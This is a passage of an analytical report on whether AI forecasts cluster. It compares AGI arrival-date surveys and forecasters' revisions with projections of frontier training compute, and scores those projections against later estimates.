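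A combined forecast can be stable even when the individual forecasts differ widely. If respondents typically differed from the average by 40 years, the average of 1,714 of them would still vary by only about one year between samples. The near-identical dates from 2016, 2019 and 2022 therefore show that the researchers asked similar populations similar questions, but not whether individual respondents agreed on a year.

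The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who answers it. The surveys ask some participants about high-level machine intelligence and others about full automation of labour, which produces the 69-year gap mentioned earlier. For full automation, when machines could carry out every occupation, the 50% date fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest survey. In the latest survey, the 50% dates for the two milestones are 56 years apart. They should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

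Grace explains in *FAQ* that the survey assigns question variants at random, so the people who get each version are similar. The gap must therefore come mainly from the questions. The gap also suggests that many respondents had no settled date beforehand and worked one out from the wording they saw. Answers formed this way can agree closely because everyone saw the same question. The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022, which may mean that researchers' views are becoming more coherent, but it is still larger than any difference between groups of forecasters discussed below.

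Changes between surveys also reflect changes in who answered. AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues until 2022 and from six in 2023, when the date fell by 12 years. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest survey, which kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws from. If these researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the combined date is later than the field as a whole expects.

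### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside members of the public. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Because the panel is ongoing, it could eventually provide a long history of revisions by the same people, which the AI Impacts surveys lack.

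*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

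The 2050 median is conditional, so it is earlier than an unconditional median would be. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), and would not reach 50% until some years later. The question also asks people to predict a consensus. A panellist who expects the technology in 2035 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit that it qualifies should answer 2040. Her answer depends on how she expects the other panellists to judge the technology, even if she has never seen their forecasts.

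On a more concrete question, about the length of task AI models can complete, the three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026 but very different dates for a later milestone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. When the panel survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours for the median expert, 3.5 for the median superforecaster and 3 for the public. The median date for reaching 8 hours was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

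Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters are close to this extrapolation, while the experts expect a marked slowdown and the public expects almost no further growth. The three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 are close together, but their dates for passing 8 hours span nine years, so comparing only the 2026 forecasts would miss the disagreement.

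Experts also disagree among themselves. Sarma and colleagues' review cites a question from the panel's 2025 surveys about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. They report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, while another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

### Dates published in 2026

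The forecasts in the table below all appeared in 2026. Three come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his date from early 2032 to mid-2030.

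Another row comes from a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI in three to five years.

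| Forecaster | When they answered | Event and condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, six authors | November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | About 2029–2031 |
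| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus participants | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
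| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | As for the superforecasters | 2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can carry out every occupation | 2098 |

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. An automated coder needs to be good at only one kind of work, so a person could consistently expect it in 2028 and panel-standard AGI in 2050. That person would have to believe that a company could do without human programmers for 22 years before AI outperformed strong professionals in the remaining desk jobs. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect a much shorter gap. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year.

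Different definitions can't explain every gap. The AI Impacts respondents had to consider every task, including physical work, while the panel considered only non-physical occupations. The respondents also answered more than a year earlier, before much of the progress the panel had seen. Yet their date is eight years before the panel's, and the gap would be wider if the panel's date were unconditional. Recognition by most panellists may take longer than feasibility, and the two groups used different methods to combine answers. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects real disagreement between conference authors and the institute's experts.

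In the Cybernews survey, 22% of respondents said that AGI had already arrived, and 30% gave neither an early date nor "never". Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the 22% as a sign of continuing disagreement over the definition of AGI. With only 103 respondents, the percentages are uncertain by up to ten points, but given how much the answers varied, the respondents probably didn't all mean the same thing by AGI.

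### Agreement within groups

Whether forecasts cluster depends on whether we compare members of one group, different groups, or changes over time. Agreement within a group is strongest at the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on the same milestone, and both had just brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half. This is unsurprising, because they work together on the same model.

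Two years is also a large disagreement when the event is expected so soon. Kokotajlo expected an automated coder a little over two years after April 2026, and Lifland a little over four. Proportionally, they disagreed as much as two people who expect AGI in 20 years and in 40. As forecasters come to expect an event soon, their dates will tend to move closer together even if their proportional disagreement stays the same, and this would look like growing consensus on a chart of published medians.

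Forecasters outside the project also use its members as reference points. Under a repost of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. When he checked his own numbers, he found he was close to Lifland on two milestones and said his views weren't very stable on reflection. His first answer would have added a data point between two published forecasts with little independent thought behind it.

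By November the project members' forecasts were closer still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

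Their reason was a new estimate from METR, which put progress at the AI developer Anthropic at about twice its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had projected for five months later. Strong public evidence makes honest forecasters converge, so the November agreement can be explained without herding. But its value depends heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic alone.

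The surveys show the opposite pattern. A large group's combined date is stable, but its members differ widely. Respondents to a survey of conference authors mostly answer alone, for a small payment, without seeing the current results. If they disagree by decades while a team of co-authors agrees to within a year or two, much of the team's agreement probably comes from shared evidence and discussion.

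### Agreement between groups

The groups' forecasts are far apart. Between April and July 2026, the median arrival dates for roughly human-level systems ranged from October 2032 on Metaculus to 2050 on the expert panel, although participants in both had access to the same news and benchmarks. Portfolio also reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Gaps this large would not remain if everyone were moving toward a single consensus.

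There may be several smaller consensuses instead. A forecast of 2040 would stand out at the AI Futures Project, and a forecast of 2028 might stand out among academic economists. If forecasters herded towards their own peers, their dates would cluster within each group and the groups would stay apart. Differences in evidence would produce the same pattern, because METR's results will affect people who follow time horizons closely differently from those who don't. The spread between groups rules out herding towards a common date for the whole field, but not herding within each group.

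### Whether dates move together

Sarma and colleagues thought that a shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models strengthened the case for those dates. The forecasts moved less uniformly over 2025 and 2026. Metaculus's date for the first general AI system moved later and stood at October 2032 in July 2026. The AI Futures dates moved later and then earlier.

Public statements show roughly how Kokotajlo's forecast has changed. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the timing of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so Kokotajlo then expected full automation of coding around the start of 2027. His median for an automated coder later moved to late 2029, and the April 2026 update brought it back to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described their dates as "slightly shorter" again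 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November their date for the superhuman researcher moved to 2027.

With so few observations, the choice of endpoints can change the conclusion. From the start of work on *AI 2027* to April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Metaculus's dates both moved later overall, Kokotajlo's by more than a year. Comparing only those two points would suggest that the forecasts moved together. But between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved quickly towards earlier dates.

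Forecasters' dates did move together in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, describes many people reconsidering their dates after METR's report, including the AI Futures authors and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Zvi thought the shift was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many of the revisions looked like people catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of work.

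Others read the evidence differently in the same month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks implied, and that the gap was growing. He urged forecasters to update in the other direction. Lists of forecasters who revised their dates leave out most of those who saw the same report and kept theirs, so these lists overstate how widely forecasters moved together.

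### What the revisions can show

Zvi's complaint concerns the revision test described in the last section. If forecasters absorb news slowly, one revision towards earlier dates should predict another. The AI Impacts series has three revisions, of 2, 12 and 5 years, all towards earlier dates. If the yearly chance of machine intelligence arriving is constant, the forecast date should move one year later for each year it doesn't arrive. Six years without it should have moved the 2016 forecast from 2061 to 2067, so the 2022 forecast of 2059 amounts to a revision of about 8 years. With the same adjustment, the later revisions are about 13 and 6 years.

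Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The respondents also differed from one survey to the next, and the biggest revision coincided with the move from two venues to six. If news reaches respondents at different times, the combined date will also move in steps, even if each respondent updates fully on hearing it.

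A better test would track the same people's forecasts over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes the first attempt, in which the 2019 team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. However, two answers per person give only one revision, and Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel could provide enough if it keeps asking the same people the same question about AGI.

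Kokotajlo's series follows one person, but it is no easier to interpret. His first large revision went later and the next went earlier, the reverse of what slow updating would produce. His dates have moved earlier in each update since, which fits Zvi's complaint better. The milestone also changed, from an automated coder to a superhuman researcher. The project originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, and in August it added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. A revision that follows a change of model may reflect only that change and no new evidence.

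The project has also checked its forecasts against outcomes, which is unusual for arrival dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events up to early 2026 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, preliminary data had raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, without allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. Kokotajlo's April date of mid-2028 falls in that period, so his revision had some support from evidence outside the model that produced it.

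Clements uses a regression to test whether forecasters tend to move towards the consensus they have seen. In November, Kokotajlo's forecast moved further from both Metaculus's 2032 and the panel's 2050, but closer to his own colleagues' forecasts. Whether this was a move towards the consensus depends on whose forecasts are counted in it, and even if everyone agreed on that, a single revision would be too little data to estimate the regression.

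## Whether projections of training compute cluster

Some projections of training compute can already be checked, unlike forecast dates for AGI. Projections published between 2018 and 2022 differed on how fast compute was growing and even on whether the growth was ending. Most projections published since 2024 put growth at four to five times a year, and most of those draw on one database, which Epoch AI maintains.

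### Projections from 2018 to 2022

The first widely used growth rate came from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). Training compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. OpenAI calculated a doubling time of 3.4 months, or slightly more than tenfold growth a year, and argued that the trend could continue "for several more years".

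Judging by OpenAI's own figures, such growth would soon become too expensive. The largest runs of the time used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world's hardware budget was about $1 trillion a year. Starting from $5 million, a cost that doubles every 3.4 months reaches $1 trillion in five years, although cheaper chips would delay this somewhat. Carey (2018) argued within weeks, in a guest post for AI Impacts, that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

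To estimate arrival dates, Cotra's 2020 report projected training compute from spending and the price of compute rather than from past training runs. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Over five years, spending multiplies by 5.7 and compute per dollar by 4, so the largest run grows by a factor of only 1.9 a year, to about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030.

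Three further assessments appeared in 2022. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) warned that the growth OpenAI had described "cannot be sustained for long" and might already have begun to slow. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that popularised deep learning in 2012. AlphaGo Zero had already reached 300,000 times by 2017, so the record had only about doubled in the following three years.

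In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. For the 16 largest-scale models since late 2015, it had doubled only every 9.9 months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, though they warned that this slower rate might be noise. Earlier, OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, and the analyst Alex Lyzhov had found one of over two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues explained that these estimates differed so much because both fitted a single trend to a small sample that mixed ordinary models with a few very large ones.

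Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also in 2022, forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the future price of computation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the median superforecaster's answers with Cotra's assumptions. The superforecasters expected the largest experiment to cost $35 million in 2024, with spending then doubling only every 8.4 years. Their price forecasts imply 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, doubling every 4.1 years. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, growing by a factor of 1.3 a year. Cotra's projection for the largest run in 2025 was 16 times as large, so any knowledge the superforecasters had of her report did not bring their forecasts close to hers.

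### Projections since 2024

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) recommended a growth rate of four to five times a year as a summary of recent growth and a baseline for the future. This range is narrower than the range of estimates behind it. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. The rate after 2018 was 4.2-fold, or 3.3-fold if the sample includes two versions of AlphaGo. Notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but growth in the largest of them slowed to about 5-fold after mid-2020, once they had caught up with the rest of the field. Epoch AI gave reasons for its choices, such as excluding AlphaGo because it spent most of its compute simulating games, but said it was not confident in its interpretation.

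A few months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked whether growth of about four times a year was physically possible for the rest of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
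| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the training process | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI's 2030 study estimates how large a training run would be feasible, but leaves open whether any developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a lower ceiling. It estimates that present technology cannot efficiently complete a run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, because moving data between chips would take too much of the time. The 2030 study allows runs of up to nine months, which explains only part of the tenfold difference between the two ceilings.

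By 2025 Epoch AI was more definite. Its *AI in 2030* argued that exponential growth in compute and investment would probably continue to 2030, unless investors lost confidence, regulators intervened, chips or energy ran short, or AI began to automate research. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still puts growth at five times a year and expects that rate to last through 2030. Outside Epoch AI, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028, a 15-fold increase in two years, or 3.9-fold a year.

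### The projections in one unit

To compare these projections, we can convert each to the largest training run it implies for the middle of 2030. Epoch AI's feasibility study started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024 after a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six years of fourfold growth multiply this by 4⁶, or 4,096:

4 × 10²⁵ × 4,096 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

which rounds to Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹. At fivefold growth the multiplier is 5⁶, or 15,625, and the result is 6 × 10²⁹. The faster rate gives a run 3.8 times as large, but it reaches the slower rate's 2030 level only ten months early. Changing the starting point has a similar effect. From Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, five years of fourfold growth lead to 5 × 10²⁹ and five years of fivefold growth to 1.6 × 10³⁰.

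| Projection | Growth per year | Stated end point | Implied largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 11× | "Several more years" | 3 × 10³⁶, if extended |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.9× from 2025 | Spending levels off near 1% of GDP | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Slower than before | Slowdown perhaps already under way | No figure |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, all models | 4× | None, a measured trend | 9 × 10²⁸, if extended |
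| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, large-scale models | 2.3× | None, a measured trend | 9 × 10²⁶, if extended |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1.3× from 2024 | 2050 | 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4× | 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI, 2026, from Grok 4 | 5× | 2030 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 2026 | 3.9× | 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 | 3 × 10²⁹, if extended |

Both 2022 extensions start from 8 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of the large-scale trend at the time, so the hundredfold gap between them comes entirely from the choice of growth rate. Even without OpenAI's trend, which nobody would extend to 2030, the projections from 2020 and 2022 span a factor of about 900. Those published since 2024 lie within a factor of about ten of each other. When compute grows four to five times a year, a factor of ten is only a year and a half of growth, so the recent projections do cluster.

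A similar projection from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) puts future compute at about a million times GPT-4's. It does not fit the table because it is for "effective" compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips.

### One database, several growth rates

Epoch AI's database accounts for much of the agreement. It grew out of the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 and now covers more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI has used it to publish growth rates of 4, 4.4 and 5 times a year, which differ because they cover different models and years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, gives 4.4 for notable models since 2010. A reader who finds these rates in separate articles could easily mistake them for independent confirmations.

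Outsiders use the same data. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest training run to date entirely from Epoch AI's estimates, and warns that figures for undisclosed models may change. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues treat compute trends as one of the more reliable inputs to AGI forecasts, and name Epoch AI among the organisations that should expand their tracking. They also say the field lacks independent validation of the influential compute-based models, and call for it.

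The same data has supported both a forecast of decline and a forecast of rapid growth. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing and that their compute was "climbing at a reduced rate". Epoch AI says the analysis behind this used its data. Epoch AI found the same slowdown around 2018, but emphasised that growth was still fourfold a year, while CSET emphasised that it was slower than in the 2010s.

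An error in the database would distort projections more if it grew over time. If every estimate were a third of the true value, the growth rate would be unaffected and every projection would also be a third of the true value, which at fivefold annual growth is a delay of eight months. If instead the estimates were right in 2020 but only a third of the true value by 2025, true growth would have been 6.2-fold a year rather than fivefold. A projection for 2030 would then be a ninth of the true value, because it would start too low and grow too slowly. Every projection that used the data would share this error.

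The error in compute estimates could plausibly grow over time because the methods have changed. Epoch AI could often count operations from published details for older models, but for many recent ones it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high because a model with better algorithms scores like one trained with more compute. As algorithms improve, this bias would make recent growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI limits the bias by calibrating only on relatively efficient models, and it declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because of this bias.

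### How the projections have done

OpenAI's trend was the first to fail. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from that level, starting at the end of 2017, it would have reached 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 180 times less. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by then the trend was too high by a factor of more than 2,000. Lohn and Musser were right that this rate could not last, but it had ended well before they wrote.

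The 2022 forecasts were too low. The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was fairly close, at about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models known at the time. But their forecast reached only 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, and Grok 3 had already passed that in early 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. The slower of Sevilla and colleagues' two trends would have put the largest run of March 2023 at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's.

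These errors suggest that forecasters tend to give the most recent years too much weight. OpenAI extrapolated from a surge and missed the pause that followed, while the forecasts of 2022 came after the pause and missed the recovery. Forecasters who share this tendency will err in the same direction at the same time, even if they never read one another's work.

Cotra's figure for 2025 looks the most accurate. She assumed 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The match was partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled. The run cost about half the $1 billion she had assumed, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much compute as she had expected. Someone who used only her spending forecast, or only her price forecast, would have been further off.

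Epoch AI tested its growth rate for training compute by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of four times a year gave 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of five times a year gave 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. This is a weak test because Epoch AI had calculated the rate from data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate between three and seven times a year, which implies between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

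Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it came a year after Epoch AI published its recommendation. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 implies 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and fivefold growth implies 1.1 × 10²⁷. Grok 4's estimated training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls between the two and corresponds to 4.3-fold growth a year. The forecast succeeded, though this check relies on Epoch AI's own estimate of Grok 4's compute.

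### GPT-5 and the trend

Until 2025 each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then post-train it, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. Pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

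After this change, the largest models and the best models were no longer the same. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times. Even an accurate projection of the largest run can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to predict capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, despite its record amount of pretraining data, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

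Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it began at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then require larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, although shortages of training data or of suitable practice tasks could prevent this.

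Scoring that prediction requires a figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, and Epoch AI's own figures are hard to reconcile. Its table of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. Its article on GPT-5 suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that budget would have bought about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the figure in the table. The lower figure implies that the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew 1.8-fold per year after GPT-4, which would be a sharp slowdown, while the higher figure implies 4.7-fold growth per year, in line with the trend.

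### Why the projections are becoming harder to score

Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models. It gives no compute estimate for several of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Benchmark scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of these reasoning models, because the models also use extra compute when answering, which raises their scores without extra training. Epoch AI names another 22 models that might be above the threshold, so a forecast of 50 such models could not have been confirmed or ruled out.

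Epoch AI's 2026 summary of known runs still lists Grok 4 as the largest. If training compute had kept growing four to five times a year, the largest run would have reached 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either growth has slowed or some developer has completed such a run without giving outsiders enough information to identify it, and the database doesn't show which. Poleg's chart, which follows the largest known run, would show a plateau in both cases.

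The LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a rare attempt to fill the gap. The author says it is for "probably Mythos 5", a closed model from Anthropic, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If it is correct, the compute used in the largest training run has grown almost exactly fourfold a year since GPT-3. If the true figure were a third as large, the rate would be 3.3, and if it were three times as large, 4.8. Even a rough figure would therefore be useful, but a single hedged estimate cannot settle whether growth has slowed.

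The meaning of training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI points out that when a developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, it is uncertain whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Experiments also use a growing amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that AI's electricity use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Two forecasters could agree on how many chips a company will have in 2030 and still differ tenfold on the size of its largest training run, because they expect the company to divide its chips differently.

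Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These totals avoid the problem of deciding where one training run ends, but they cannot be used to score the older projections, and they are again one organisation's estimates.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several recent analyses project that growth in compute will slow in the late 2020s, for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If a third means a third of the growth in logarithmic terms, fivefold annual growth would fall to 5^(2/3), or 2.9-fold, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

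Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold. So far the leading developers have grown faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fivefold a year and the total 2.5-fold, their share would double annually and reach 100% in about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) gives no such date, but says top developers may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips.

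*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI capabilities. It uses OpenAI's press-reported forecast of its compute spending to 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar will keep rising at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the old trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

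They connect compute to METR's time horizon through a model of research. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Since both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that they remain proportional:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

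These are exponential growth rates, so halving the rate for compute means going from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. On OpenAI's spending path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, four years later than the 2029 date from simple extrapolation. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because AI reaches a given horizon later at the higher success rate and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

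As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

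Their conclusion differs from the consensus much more than their data does. Epoch AI is the source of the evidence for steady compute growth and of most of the figures for OpenAI's past spending. The method for converting dollars to FLOP comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The new input is OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, and the company can revise its spending plans at any time.

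The model also assumes that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits progress in algorithms, which rules out AI speeding up research by doing researchers' work. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against that assumption. If the estimate is right, time horizons could keep growing quickly after 2028 even if growth in compute slows as Whitfill and colleagues project.

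## How shared models and measurements produce agreement

Many arrival forecasts, like the projection by Whitfill and colleagues, draw on the same few sources, so forecasters can make the same errors without reading each other's dates. The two most important tools are biological anchors, a 2020 model that turns assumptions about computation into a date, and METR's time horizon.

### From computation to a date

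Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model forecasts transformative AI for the year when a developer can first afford the computation needed to train it.

The computation needed is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has built such a system. Sarma and colleagues explain that Cotra used biology as a guide, drawing on the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, and the computation involved in all of evolution. Even estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so the model spreads probability over a wide range of requirements.

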